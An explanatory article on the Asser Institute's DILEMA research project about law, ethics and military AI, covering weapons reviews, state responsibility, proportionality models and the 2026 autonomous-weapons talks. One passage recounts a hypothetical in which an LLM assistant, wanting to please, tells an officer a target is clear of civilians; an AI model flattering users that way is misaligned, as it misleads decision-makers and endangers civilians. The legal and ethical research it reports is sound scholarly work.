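# DILEMA: the Asser Institute's research project on law, ethics and military AI

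## How the project began, who took part and what it asked

DILEMA (Designing International Law and Ethics into Military Artificial Intelligence) is a research project on the use of AI by armed forces. It started in September 2020 at the T.M.C. Asser Institute, a research centre for international and European law in The Hague with close ties to the University of Amsterdam. Bérénice Boutin, an international lawyer at the institute, led the project, and the Dutch Research Council (NWO) funded it. Boutin brought together lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists to study how armed forces can use AI to support soldiers' judgement without replacing it.

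By then, diplomats and campaigners had argued for years about "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Boutin's team studied much more than weapons. In *Responsible use of AI technologies in the military context* (2019), the Amsterdam Center for International Law listed reconnaissance, intelligence gathering and the ranking of possible targets among the tasks that AI was likely to affect.

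### Origins and funding

Boutin came to military AI after studying an older legal problem, namely who is responsible when several states fight together and something goes wrong. She wrote her doctorate on it at the University of Amsterdam, finishing in 2015, and pursued it in the publications on peacekeeping, partnered warfare and cyber operations listed on her Asser Institute profile. In 2018 and 2019 the Gerda Henkel Foundation, a German research funder, supported her project on increasingly autonomous military technologies and state responsibility, the international law on when a state is responsible for breaching its obligations. She returned to that subject in a 2023 article written as part of DILEMA.

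The much larger Dutch grant, of €615,000, followed on 27 November 2019. It was one of five awards in a programme on responsible innovation, "Designing for public values in a digital world", according to the Asser Institute's *Asser researcher wins NWO grant to research AI in the military context*. NWO ran the programme with the city of The Hague and four ministries, including Defence (Amsterdam Law School, 2019). Boutin's project was then called "Agency and Compliance by Design in Military AI Technologies".

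The institute gives two end dates for the project. *About the Project*, which also lists the project number (MVI.19.017), gives a length of four years from September 2020, so the project would end at the end of August 2024. The institute's project record gives 31 December 2024. The later date fits better, since the team had workshops planned for October and November 2024.

### A commander and a proposed target

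A commander might have to decide whether to strike a building that software has labelled a "probable weapons store". The software has processed hours of drone footage and intercepted calls, and it recommends a strike. International humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties fight an armed conflict and protects people who take no part in it, sets three main rules for that decision. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, spells out these rules, which also bind states outside the treaty as customary law.

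*Distinction* means that the commander may aim only at lawful targets. A building is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A weapons store meets this test, but the block of flats next door does not. *Proportionality* forbids an attack even on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The treaty contains no formula for this, and one is hard to imagine because lives and military advantage have no common unit. *Precautions* are the feasible steps that spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing a weapon and a moment that reduce the harm, warning people where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different.

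Lawyers judge such decisions by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. Much of that information now comes from software, so they also have to ask whether a reasonable commander would accept the label on the screen or want a second source, and how long it would be reasonable to wait for one. The drafters of 1977 did not have such systems in mind, and two of the project's doctoral researchers later wrote their theses on how AI affects this kind of legal judgement.

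In an interview with Stories of Purpose, Jonathan Kwik, a lawyer at the Asser Institute, described how the tendency of large language models to please their users could make the decision go wrong. An assistant might tell an officer that a military objective is clear of civilians, because the officer hoped to hear that, when a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. Kwik's case is hypothetical, but it shows how one error can affect how all three rules are applied. The building may still be a lawful target. However, the commander now weighs the military advantage against an expected civilian toll of zero, and verification, which should have caught the mistake, has failed.

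The software in this example is an AI decision-support system, which means it informs a military decision that a human formally takes. It would become part of an autonomous weapon system if it were connected to a missile launcher and could select and attack targets without further human action once someone had switched it on. The distinction is clear on paper but may be much less so in an operations room, where a commander who gets a new proposal every two minutes and approves them all has still formally taken every decision. Boutin's team made this worry central from the start. In the research plan, which the Asser Institute published as *Research Project*, they asked whether some supporting tools "in reality substitute for human decisions".

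In a paper that came partly out of DILEMA, Kwik et al. observed that states, international organisations and commentators all agree that any weapon containing AI must comply with international humanitarian law, but disagree about whether engineers can design AI that does.

Much of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons centres on *meaningful human control*, the idea that humans must keep real control over the use of force. Ingvild Bode, a political scientist who studies how weapons change international norms, wrote for HCSS (2025) that various international initiatives now recognise a sufficient level of human control as a principle, sometimes under other names such as "human oversight" or "human judgement". But people can accept the phrase and mean very different things by it. They may disagree, for example, about whether an approval every two minutes counts.

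DILEMA's researchers preferred to speak of *human agency*, the human capacity to perceive, deliberate, set goals and decide, which technology can support or narrow. People can keep control in the ordinary sense while their agency narrows. For example, a commander may be able to veto every strike but see only the buildings that the software has put on the screen, and the veto does not help the commander notice what is missing.

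### Why, where and how

Boutin's team divided the main question into three parts: why human involvement in certain military functions is essential, where it matters most, and how to ensure it by technical means. It planned to recruit one researcher for each part.

The project gave the question of *why* to a philosopher. Boutin's proposal assumed that human agency makes it possible to realise public values and is necessary both for obeying international law and for holding anyone to account. She wanted someone to test that assumption. The result affects whether a commander must remain part of the decision to attack. Suppose software followed the rules of distinction and proportionality more reliably than tired officers do. If human agency is valuable only as a means to lawful attacks, that would be an argument for taking the commander out of the decision. But if accountability requires a person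 who understood the attack and chose it, the commander has to stay, however good the software gets.

The question of *where* was assigned to a doctoral researcher in international law. The plan was to draw fine distinctions between kinds of military activity and kinds of AI instead of judging "military AI" as a whole. It also covered the purchase of new technology, a stage that lawyers had explored relatively little. In the example, much of the commander's legal position depends on what the ministry checked before it bought the targeting software, perhaps years earlier.

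The *how* question went to a computer scientist, who was to develop methods for building legal norms into military systems and for certifying that a system complies with them. The team wanted to identify what an examiner should look at, not to write specifications. They also wanted to find out how far designing for lawfulness overlaps with designing for safety and effectiveness.

Alongside these three tracks, Boutin planned a "Hague Consensus on Public Values for Military AI". Experts from law, ethics, the military, psychology and engineering would meet twice a year to agree on which values should guide design, and an online survey would gather the general public's views. Engineers would then express those values and the legal standards as goal-functions, which are quantities for a system to optimise. This was the boldest part of the plan and also the most doubtful, because a goal-function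 needs an exchange rate between lives and military advantage, which the law of proportionality leaves to judgement. The team did hold a public consultation on values. At a related workshop, *Critical Reflections on AI Ethics Principles and Societal Inputs*, they raised more sceptical questions, including what use lists of ethical principles have alongside existing law.

### The team and its partners

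When the project opened, the Asser Institute named a small team led by Boutin. Two University of Amsterdam professors, Terry Gill and Tom van Engers, were supervisors, and van Engers also worked at the Dutch applied-research organisation TNO. Taylor Woodcock was doctoral researcher, Klaudia Klonowska was junior researcher, and the international lawyer Janne Nijman was adviser. Klonowska later began a doctorate within the project as well.

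A later list, the Asser Institute's *Project Team*, includes eight core members. Five are lawyers: Boutin, Woodcock, Klonowska, Magdalena Pacholska and Marten Zwanenburg, a professor of military law who also teaches at the Netherlands Defence Academy. Sadjad Soltanzadeh covered ethics and the philosophy of technology, Tomasz Zurek did the computer science, and van Engers, a professor of legal knowledge management, combined law and computing. Marta Bo, who works on international criminal law, and Kwik were associate researchers. Kwik's post was in a related military AI project, ELSA Lab Defence.

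Pacholska's work was funded by her own Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, a European Union grant for individual researchers. The contribution to the institute was €263,358.72, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. She had previously been a legal adviser at the Polish General Command of the Armed Forces. Her project, "Implementing International Responsibility for AI in Military Practice", dealt with responsibility after a strike, such as whether the commander, the state or both must answer for it if the building turns out to have been full of civilians, and by what procedure. She saw no prospect of consensus, and she noted that the European Commission had left military uses out of its 2020 White Paper on AI.

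The original consortium included TNO, the defence-electronics firm Thales Nederland, the peace organisation PAX, the think tank The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) and the Graduate Institute in Geneva. The NATO Office of Legal Affairs, the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, the city of The Hague and the Dutch Ministry of Defence joined as further partners. The ministry, which buys weapons, also helped to run the funding programme. Its dual role gave the researchers access to people who would use the results, and is relevant when reading their policy advice.

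### Lectures, a conference and courses

Between December 2020 and November 2024 the team invited nine outside speakers to lecture to researchers, students and professionals. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, opened the series with *Artificial intelligence, autonomous weapon systems, and accidents in war*. She argued that unintended harm in war may already leave no one accountable, and that new technologies worsen this gap by adding sources of error and misdirecting the blame. She saw this as a case for mechanisms that hold states accountable. In February 2021 William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, discussed the rules relevant to autonomous weapons. A month later Margarita Konaev, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, spoke on trust between soldiers and machines, where both too little and too much are dangerous.

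Bode's lecture of November 2021, *Which Practices Shape Norms?*, was the most awkward for the diplomats in Geneva, who were discussing human control as a new norm for future weapons. Bode argued that armed forces had long used weapons with autonomous features, and that through designing, training on and firing these weapons they had already come to accept a weaker form of control as normal. Her evidence came largely from air defence systems. If she is right, a treaty that merely repeats the word "control" could approve that weaker form.

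The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argued in April 2021 that AI disrupts the concepts people use to assess it, such as agency and responsibility. Sven Nyholm, also a philosopher, asked in November 2022 whether robots can act morally or be wronged, given that traditional moral theories take human beings as their model. The last three lectures were in 2024. Tim Sweijs of HCSS examined the obstacles to international norms, including the technology itself and rivalry between states. Dustin Lewis of Harvard Law School distinguished settled legal questions from open ones. Rupert Barrett-Taylor, a former British defence analyst, complained that armed forces had come to treat war as a management problem in which efficiency is the aim and violence is almost incidental.

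The project's main public event was a free two-day conference in The Hague on 12 and 13 October 2023, which was fully booked. The *DILEMA 2023 Conference* booklet lists nineteen papers in six panels, on subjects from legal responsibility to deterrence. Noam Lubell of the University of Essex gave a keynote on whether the law requires human judgement in critical decisions, a legal version of the project's "why" question. The political theorist Elke Schwarz gave the other keynote, on moral agency. Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, from a peace research institute in Frankfurt, spoke about large language models less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. She thought that most military uses of these models would count as decision support, and that the duty to review new weapons arguably covers such uses.

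In 2019, before DILEMA began, the institute launched a one-week Winter Academy on Artificial Intelligence and International Law for researchers, advanced students, policy advisers and people from industry. Armed conflict was one of its five themes, alongside the technology itself, AI for good, responsibility and governance. Boutin coordinated the course, and her team became a large part of its staff. In the online edition of February 2022, Zurek gave the technical introduction, Soltanzadeh taught philosophy, and Boutin, Bo, Pacholska and Klonowska taught the whole day on armed conflict. The academy moved to spring in 2023 and ran again in April 2024, which appears to be its most recent edition.

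In 2026 the Asser Institute was still running a shorter and more specialised course, a two-day training on military AI held with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on 21 and 22 May. It cost €1,095 and was intended for diplomats, legal advisers, military staff, companies and civil society groups. The syllabus covers autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, IHL, the responsibility of states and individuals, and the current international negotiations. The institute plans to reopen registration in 2027.

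## Legal research on state responsibility and weapons reviews

In one of DILEMA's first legal articles, Klaudia Klonowska asked whether a defence ministry has to check the lawfulness of the software it buys as it would check that of a missile. Her question covered software that gives commanders information about possible targets, such as the label "probable weapons store". In late 2022 Bérénice Boutin and Magdalena Pacholska each examined who is responsible when a strike goes wrong. Both concluded, with different arguments, that the international law on state responsibility could deal with AI.

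### Reviewing software that fires nothing

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer can clear the item, reject it or attach conditions. A new missile plainly needs a review, but targeting software is a harder case because the drafters did not define "weapon", "means" or "method of warfare".

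Klonowska addressed the problem in *Article 36* (2022), a chapter in the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*. Klonowska (2022) also explained the argument to a wider audience on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Lawyers had long read "means and methods" as a weapon's design and the way soldiers use it. In 2003 Justin McClelland, who carried out legal reviews for the British armed forces, separated the terms, defining a means of warfare as equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force, such as a mine-clearance vehicle. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, then applied the duty of review to cyber tools, some of which cause harm only at the end of a long chain of effects. Klonowska saw no good reason to exempt software that picks out a person or a building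 for someone else to attack.

The comparison with cyber tools is imperfect because malicious code can do its damage without a further human decision, whereas a person still has to act on a recommended target. Klonowska answered that people who work with such software lose practice in judging for themselves and tend to defer to its output, which is known as automation bias. The software can then become an integral part of the decision even though it never acts autonomously.

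Her chapter proposed four criteria, and an item that meets all of them needs a review before anyone deploys it:

- it poses a challenge to the application of IHL;
- it is integral to military decision-making;
- it has a significant impact on military operations;
- it contributes to critical offensive capabilities.

The blog post put the last two criteria in more practical terms. A reviewer should ask whether the item turns raw information into something a commander can act on, and whether the armed forces intend to use it in the conduct of hostilities. Software that recognises targets in a video feed meets the first test, but a camera that only displays the feed does not. The commander's software would meet all four criteria.

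Russell Buchan, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, has since reached much the same conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) applied McClelland's definition to three systems that Israel used in Gaza. Lavender marks suspected members of armed groups, Where's Daddy? tracks them to their homes, and Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. He considers all three means of warfare because they inform targeting, even though humans make the final decision. In his view, software that only maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate does not qualify.

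A wider reading of Article 36 makes little difference in states that carry out no reviews. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to carry out reviews. The United States, which is not a party, has a policy of reviewing weapons and weapon systems, but not means of warfare in general. Buchan finds a partial remedy in Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "respect and ensure respect for" humanitarian law. He argues that a state cannot do this without checking new tools before it fields them. This duty also binds states outside the protocol, but it starts later in a weapon's life than the Article 36 duty and covers only humanitarian law.

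The reviewer is usually a lawyer who needs engineers to explain the training process and the test results. Even if a system distinguishes fighters from civilians well in tests, its success may be luck if nobody can explain it, and the system may fail in surroundings that its training data did not cover. An enemy can also alter the appearance of a school bus so that software identifies it as a military transport. If the engineers cannot resolve these doubts, Buchan would have the reviewer restrict the system to defensive tasks or stable environments, or require direct human control throughout. As an illustration, a reviewer of the commander's software might ask how often the label "probable weapons store" had been wrong and in what kind of town, and then approve the software for open country only.

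The answers to those questions can go out of date. An ICRC blog post (2019) warned that if a weapon changes in use, its earlier review stops being valid on deployment. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their life. Buchan thinks Article 36 requires less, because an existing system becomes "new" only after a material change. Turning defensive cyber software into a tool that pursues the enemy on its own networks would require a new review, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. Much targeting software falls between these examples. A model retrained on recent footage does the same job as before but may make different mistakes, and if those mistakes concern who is a civilian, the change is hard to call immaterial. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on cyber weapons, which also evolve, to help determine when a learning system should trigger a new review.

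Testing is a practical obstacle under any of these approaches. In a briefing for talks in Geneva in June 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) warned that armed forces were adopting AI faster than anyone could test it, so it was being tested on the battlefield.

### Whose act is the strike?

Reviews are meant to prevent unlawful attacks. When one happens anyway, the rules of state responsibility apply, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out in 2001. A state is responsible for conduct that is *attributable* to it, meaning that the law treats the conduct as the state's own, and that *breaches* one of its international obligations. The state must then stop the breach, make reparation and, where appropriate, offer guarantees that it will not repeat the breach. Unlike a criminal prosecutor, a claimant does not normally have to prove that anyone intended the breach.

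In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin (2022) argued that lawyers must identify human conduct before attributing it to a state, because the rules refer only to human acts and omissions. Some lawyers consider attribution easy because soldiers are organs of the state, so whatever they do in their official capacity is the state's conduct, with or without AI. Boutin thought this overlooked the operator who formally supervises a system but cannot influence the outcome, and who may have contributed nothing that counts as conduct. Boutin therefore looked for the people whose decisions did contribute to the breach, and examined four situations.

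In the simplest case, a soldier can see the target and uses object recognition only as an aid, so the soldier's own acts are the basis for attribution. The operator of an air-defence system in automatic mode may be able to abort an attack but has very little time or information for doing so, so Boutin based attribution instead on those who decided to activate the system and set its limits. Decision-support software is a grey area between the two. Attribution can rest on the operator if they had real control, or otherwise on the officials and officers who chose to adopt the system.

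Boutin's last case was a speculative future machine so independent that its behaviour has no meaningful link to human conduct. Lawyers could treat such a machine as an agent of the state in its own right. She found this problematic because it suggests that machines can have moral agency or legal personality, and she preferred to preserve the human role. She concluded that there is no responsibility gap for states. As systems become more autonomous, the relevant conduct moves from the operator to the people who chose the system.

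Suppose the commander approves the strike and it kills the family sheltering in the building. If the commander had time to study the footage and was free to refuse, the relevant conduct is the approval. If proposals came every two minutes and nobody could examine them, the relevant conduct under Boutin's analysis is that of the officers and officials who introduced the software on those terms. The same state is responsible either way, if there was a breach. To establish one, a claimant might show that the commander skipped a feasible second check, or that officials deployed the system without verifying its reliability.

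### Responsibility before anyone fires

A breach does not require damage, so Boutin concluded that a state can be responsible for how it builds or buys military AI even if no one ever uses the system in an attack. She based the state's duty on Article 36, Common Article 1 and the obligation to protect human rights. In her view, these together require "compliance-by-design", which means that states must build their legal obligations into a system from the outset and throughout development, training and testing.

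She accepted that distinction and proportionality may not be reducible to code. If a system cannot be made to comply with a rule, the state has to stop developing it or redesign it so that humans are sufficiently involved. If the state does neither, it fails in its duty of diligence. A ministry that buys from a company has to seek information and test the product itself, and cannot use the supplier's secrecy as an excuse.

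In the illustration, the ministry might have signed the contract even though the supplier refused to disclose how often the software mistook homes for weapons stores. Under Boutin's argument, the ministry's failure to check could already be a breach, years before the commander's strike.

This is the most useful part of her article for prevention, but the hardest to enforce. Armed forces usually keep reviews secret, so other states may never learn of such a breach. States could also disagree about how much testing "diligence" requires. Boutin called for technical protocols for testing and certification to make the standard more concrete.

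### Allies, exporters and companies

A state can also incur responsibility in connection with what others do, but for breaching its own duties rather than for the other party's act as such. The Commission's rules forbid a state from knowingly aiding or assisting another state's wrongful act, and Boutin argued that Common Article 1 also covers a state that ought to have known. She considered coalitions in which one state sends AI-generated target proposals to another on the understanding that the recipient will verify them. If the recipient strikes without proper checks and the supplier becomes aware of it, for instance because mistakes keep recurring, the supplier may also be responsible. Similarly, the Arms Trade Treaty bars a transfer if the exporting state knows that the items would be used for war crimes. In Boutin's view, the treaty arguably covers AI that can become part of a weapon.

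In her account, states must take reasonable steps, mainly through regulation, to keep private companies under their jurisdiction from causing human rights violations. The companies themselves do not bear international responsibility under this body of law.

The label on the commander's screen might have come from an ally. The ally could be held responsible if it had seen the commander's unit approve every proposal, learned of earlier strikes on homes and kept sending targets. The developer's home country might also be responsible if it had failed to take reasonable measures to regulate the company.

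The threshold for assistance may be higher in practice than Boutin's examples suggest. Wusuntokewo Francine Zigane, a doctoral researcher at the University of Lille, reviewed the same rules in 2026 in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* She argues that the assisting state must both know the circumstances and give the aid with a view to facilitating the wrongful act. She thinks US support for Israel appears to meet these conditions, but that conclusion depends on contested facts about Israeli operations and American aims.

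Zigane also explained that any state may invoke another's responsibility for breaking the basic rules of humanitarian law, even if its own citizens were not harmed, because those rules protect interests shared by all states. It can respond with lawful measures such as suspending arms transfers. Few states do so, which Zigane attributes to alliances and the economics of the arms trade. A family bombed by mistake therefore depends on some government finding it worthwhile to act.

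### When a mistaken attack breaks no rule

In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) tested the law on the case that opponents of autonomous weapons fear most, an accidental attack on civilians. In the paper's scenario, "state Alpha" runs a military base near a front line. An automated defence system watches the perimeter for armed people who show hostile intent. One night, villagers fleeing an attack approach through the fields, carrying machetes for protection. They do not heed the base's lights and audio warnings, and the system identifies them as a potential target.

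In the first variant, the commander asks human sentries for confirmation. They wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander authorises fire. Pacholska assumed that no further precaution was feasible. Some scholars think Alpha has still violated the rule of distinction, because the treaty forbids making civilians the object of attack and does not mention intent. Pacholska found more support for the view that an attack based on an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation. She relied on a 2005 award of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a 2017 ruling of the UK High Court and the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States, but called this support "modest". She also rejected a popular argument for her own view, which is that states often pay victims of such mistakes without admitting liability. States pay in the same way after obvious violations,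 so the payments are not evidence of whether an attack was lawful.

If there was no breach, Alpha is not responsible. Pacholska accepted that this leaves a gap but denied that AI creates it. The result would be the same if the error had come from the sentries alone. Alpha's responsibility depends on whether the commander did everything feasible to verify the target.

In the second variant, a fully autonomous system, of a kind that does not yet exist, fires without human approval. Nobody did everything feasible, so there is a breach, and it is attributable to Alpha because the commander, an organ of the state, chose to use the weapon. Pacholska did not require a causal link between the commander's act and the harm, whereas Boutin looked for human conduct that contributed to the breach. Pacholska's approach is simpler if the only question is whether the state is responsible, but Boutin's is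 more helpful for working out what the state did wrong and therefore what it has to change.

Pacholska was uneasy that, under her own analysis, a commander might be punished for using a complex weapon that had passed its legal review and then malfunctioned in conditions like those of the tests. She therefore suggested that lawyers could treat a fully autonomous weapon as an agent of the state, so that its acts would be attributed to the state directly rather than through the commander. This is close to the approach Boutin had resisted. To address the worry about moral agency, Pacholska limited the idea to state responsibility, and she stressed that it was a proposal for future law.

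Her claim that AI raises no unique problem is convincing about the legal test but less reassuring about outcomes. If the commander in the earlier example attacks the building and kills the family after making every check that time allowed, this may be a lawful mistake on Pacholska's reading. If software produces many more plausible proposals, the same test could excuse many more deaths. Pacholska left open whether wrong intelligence from an AI system is a mistake of fact or a technical error, and warned against excusing every malfunction as a technical error.

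Whichever label applies, a lawful accident may leave the victims without redress, as Crootof warned in the project's opening lecture. One remedy is strict liability, under which a state would pay for the harm its systems cause even if it had been careful. International law already imposes strict liability for some hazards, such as falling space objects. Boutin thought states should discuss a similar regime for military AI but noted that it would require new rules.

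### The gap for individuals

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote about a "responsibility gap" for learning machines. In discussions of war, the term usually refers to the responsibility of individuals. A court cannot punish a machine, and it may be unable to convict the people involved because war crimes generally require a guilty mind. DILEMA's Marta Bo examined this problem in a 2021 article in the *Journal of International Criminal Justice*. The article focused on the mental element of the war crime of attacking civilians in the Statute of the International Criminal Court.

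The commander's strike shows why that element matters. A commander who sincerely believed the building held only weapons did not intend to attack civilians. The case is harder if the commander knew the label was often wrong and approved the strike anyway, because a prosecutor would have to show that accepting such a risk amounts to the intent the crime requires. State responsibility mostly avoids this difficulty. It can oblige a state to pay and to change its practice, but it does not put anyone on trial. Boutin and Pacholska both treated it as a complement to criminal law, and neither claimed that it fills the gap for individuals.

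### The dispute in November 2026

By 2026 the debate included real cases. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an Asser Institute researcher who was not part of the DILEMA team, discussed them after the project had ended. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It flew without any link to them, steered by a commercially available Nvidia chip. The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz pointed out that the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim".

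Castellanos-Jankiewicz argued that a draft text by government experts left an "enforcement gap" for weapons that operate unobserved. The text covered human control before and during deployment. Once an enemy jams a drone's signal, however, only what people did before launch can matter, and it may be impossible to establish afterwards what the drone detected. If the weapon kills in a way its commander could not foresee during that period, the commander is unlikely to face prosecution. The draft also gave no responsibility to the companies that build such systems. He called for a treaty with enforceable duties for states and liability for companies.

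His argument is strongest for individuals and companies. For states, the July strike resembles Boutin's second situation. Russian operators chose the category of target and launched the drone, which is enough to attribute the strike to Russia. A claimant would still have to prove a breach, either because the tanks were not a lawful target or because the operators neglected feasible precautions. The second is especially hard to prove without a record of the flight. New duties to keep records or to avoid unobserved attacks would help with this, but a treaty that only repeated that states are responsible would add little.

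The ICRC (2026) had also called for binding rules, because the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance exactly whom or what it will strike. States had a chance to start negotiating them at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Halfway through the week, the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* showed broad support for a binding text. But the conference works by consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left unsettled.

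The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* that the expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be binding. Løvold expects that a later meeting could delay a binding protocol again. Until states agree on one, claims over strikes like the one in Zaporizhzhia depend on the existing law that Boutin and Pacholska analysed.

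## Law in code, human agency and the REAIM summits

Boutin wanted states to build their legal obligations into a system from the start. Tomasz Zurek, the project's computer scientist, worked with Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers on what that might look like in software. Their 2022 paper, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, described a hypothetical weapon that tests every possible attack against IHL before carrying one out. Their 2023 paper, *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, gave a more formal version.

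They were answering lawyers who thought no machine could apply distinction or proportionality. To show how the legal tests fit together, they gave the machine all of a commander's tasks, including the choice of target. A real device might do only one of these tasks. For example, a drone could find the least harmful way of attacking while a commander makes every other decision.

### A weapon that checks the law

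The design follows the targeting cycle, the steps by which NATO commanders get from a military goal to a strike and then assess the results. The software would work as follows:

1. It lists the attacks available in the current situation, each a combination of target, weapon and method of delivery.
2. It removes any attack aimed at people or objects that the law protects.
3. It predicts the possible results of each remaining attack and how likely they are.
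4. It scores every result for military advantage and for the welfare of civilians, then averages the scores, giving likelier results more weight.
5. It runs five tests on each attack.
6. It ranks the attacks that pass all five by military advantage. If none passes, it does not attack.

The five tests can run at the same time. The proportionality test rejects attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive, and the minimisation test looks for the attack with the least harm relative to its advantage. Another test applies Article 57(3) of the First Additional Protocol, which requires an attacker to choose the target that endangers civilians least when several offer a similar advantage. The remaining tests check the attack against weapons treaties and the commander's goals. The software can repeat the process when new information arrives.

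People have to supply a great deal before the software can work. The commander sets the goals as minimum scores that an attack must reach. Someone also has to list the forbidden weapons, decide when harm becomes excessive and choose which improbable results to ignore. Above all, the software needs a way to score results. Experts could write a formula, or engineers could train a model on many possible results that people have scored.

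The step that removes unlawful targets is the weakest part of the design, because Zurek and colleagues assumed that it works. They expected software to tell military from civilian aircraft in the near future, but accepted that it is much harder to recognise a civilian who is taking a direct part in the fighting. This step would determine whether the villagers with machetes in Pacholska's scenario could be attacked.

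The authors wanted the legal tests to consist of explicit rules, so that an investigator could later see why an attack had passed. They were willing to leave prediction and scoring to less transparent machine learning, because human commanders cannot explain their exact weightings either. Any commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but reasonable commanders may disagree about whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside, and the law requires only that their judgement be reasonable.

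This arrangement lets an investigator check the arithmetic but does not explain the numbers that go into it. The investigator could confirm that the harm score was below the limit without learning why a family of five had received that score. Zurek and colleagues acknowledged that the scoring was the main difficulty and probably the most controversial part of their approach.

### Putting numbers on proportionality

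The project had already modelled proportionality separately, for software that advises a commander. Zurek, Woodcock, Pacholska and van Engers presented this work at a workshop in December 2021 and published it in January 2022 as *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law*. Their model represents military advantage and civilian welfare as "values" that the result of an attack can satisfy to different degrees. The score for military advantage combines more specific scores, such as those for ground gained and disruption of the enemy's activities. Civilian welfare covers people's lives, health, possessions and infrastructure.

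Kwik and colleagues expressed the comparison as a ratio. An attack is lawful if expected civilian harm divided by expected military advantage is no greater than a limit, *p*. The example below uses the commander's "probable weapons store" and invented numbers, including a limit of 0.5 and a goal of at least 5 points of military advantage.

| Option | Military advantage | Expected civilian harm | Harm ÷ advantage | Proportionate? | Meets the goal? |
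|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bomb by day | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | No | Yes |
| Small missile at night | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | Yes | Yes |
| Blocking the access road | 2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | Yes | No |

The missile's harm score of 2 assumes a 20% chance that a family is inside, with their presence counted as 10 points of harm, and an 80% chance that the building is empty. The missile is the only option that passes both tests, but it would fail too if the chance of a family being inside rose above 30%. If someone had set the limit at 0.8, the heavy bomb would be proportionate, and the law does not specify which limit is right.

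The example also reveals a flaw in the published formulas. The minimisation test compares every available attack and passes only the one with the lowest ratio, which here is blocking the road. But blocking the road fails the commander's goal, and the missile now fails minimisation because its ratio is higher. Read literally, the formulas therefore allow no attack. Yet the law, as the paper describes it, lets a commander reject a less harmful option if it sacrifices too much military advantage. Engineers could fix this by comparing only the attacks that pass the other tests.

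The proportionality formula in the 2023 article also contains an error, probably a misprint. It uses a civilian-welfare score, which falls as harm rises, but approves an attack only if the military advantage is *at most* a certain multiple of that score. A more valuable target would therefore be harder to approve. Kwik and colleagues had warned that the legal tests would need formal verification, and these errors support that warning.

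The device remained a design, and the 2022 paper on it did not include any such verification. Zurek and colleagues referred readers to the working paper on proportionality for experimental evidence on some of the tests. They left open, for future research, whether a model could learn the scoring from human labels.

Others have since simulated the same judgement. In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025), a simulated operator and an AI agent assessed proportionality together. The balance they struck was lawful at first but broke down when the surroundings became very uncertain, with the military advantage turning negative while the expected civilian harm stayed high. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measures the legal and moral risks of large language models' targeting decisions.

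An expert note from HCSS warned in May 2025 that decision-support tools could reduce proportionality to a calculation and sideline human judgement. This criticism applies to Zurek's model if a commander treats its ratio as the answer. The model is easier to defend as a way to make people state their assumptions, such as how likely it is that a family is inside the target.

### What machines can take over

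Sadjad Soltanzadeh, the project's philosopher, approached the same question by looking at human work. In *Strictly Human* (2022), he asked whether autonomous systems can replace people in their activities. He argued that one should study the activity before the technology. An activity has overall goals and governing norms, and people take various steps to achieve the goals and follow the norms.

On this view, a machine's technical abilities cannot settle whether it can replace a commander. Counting the people in drone footage is a step in planning a strike, and software may do it better than a tired analyst. But the count is useful only because someone wants to achieve something with the strike and has to avoid excessive harm. Zurek's device is fairly consistent with this view, because it automates the steps but people have to provide the goals and the limit on harm.

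Soltanzadeh later examined the concept of agency, which philosophers have traditionally defined as a capacity that depends on an agent's own properties, such as the ability to think or to will something. According to the Asser Institute's *New Publication on Metaphysics of Agency* (2024), he considered this definition inadequate both for explaining how people and machines interact and for governing technology. He proposed defining agency as *impact* instead. He regarded such concepts as tools that may be useful for one purpose and not for another, so he did not claim that his definition was the only correct one.

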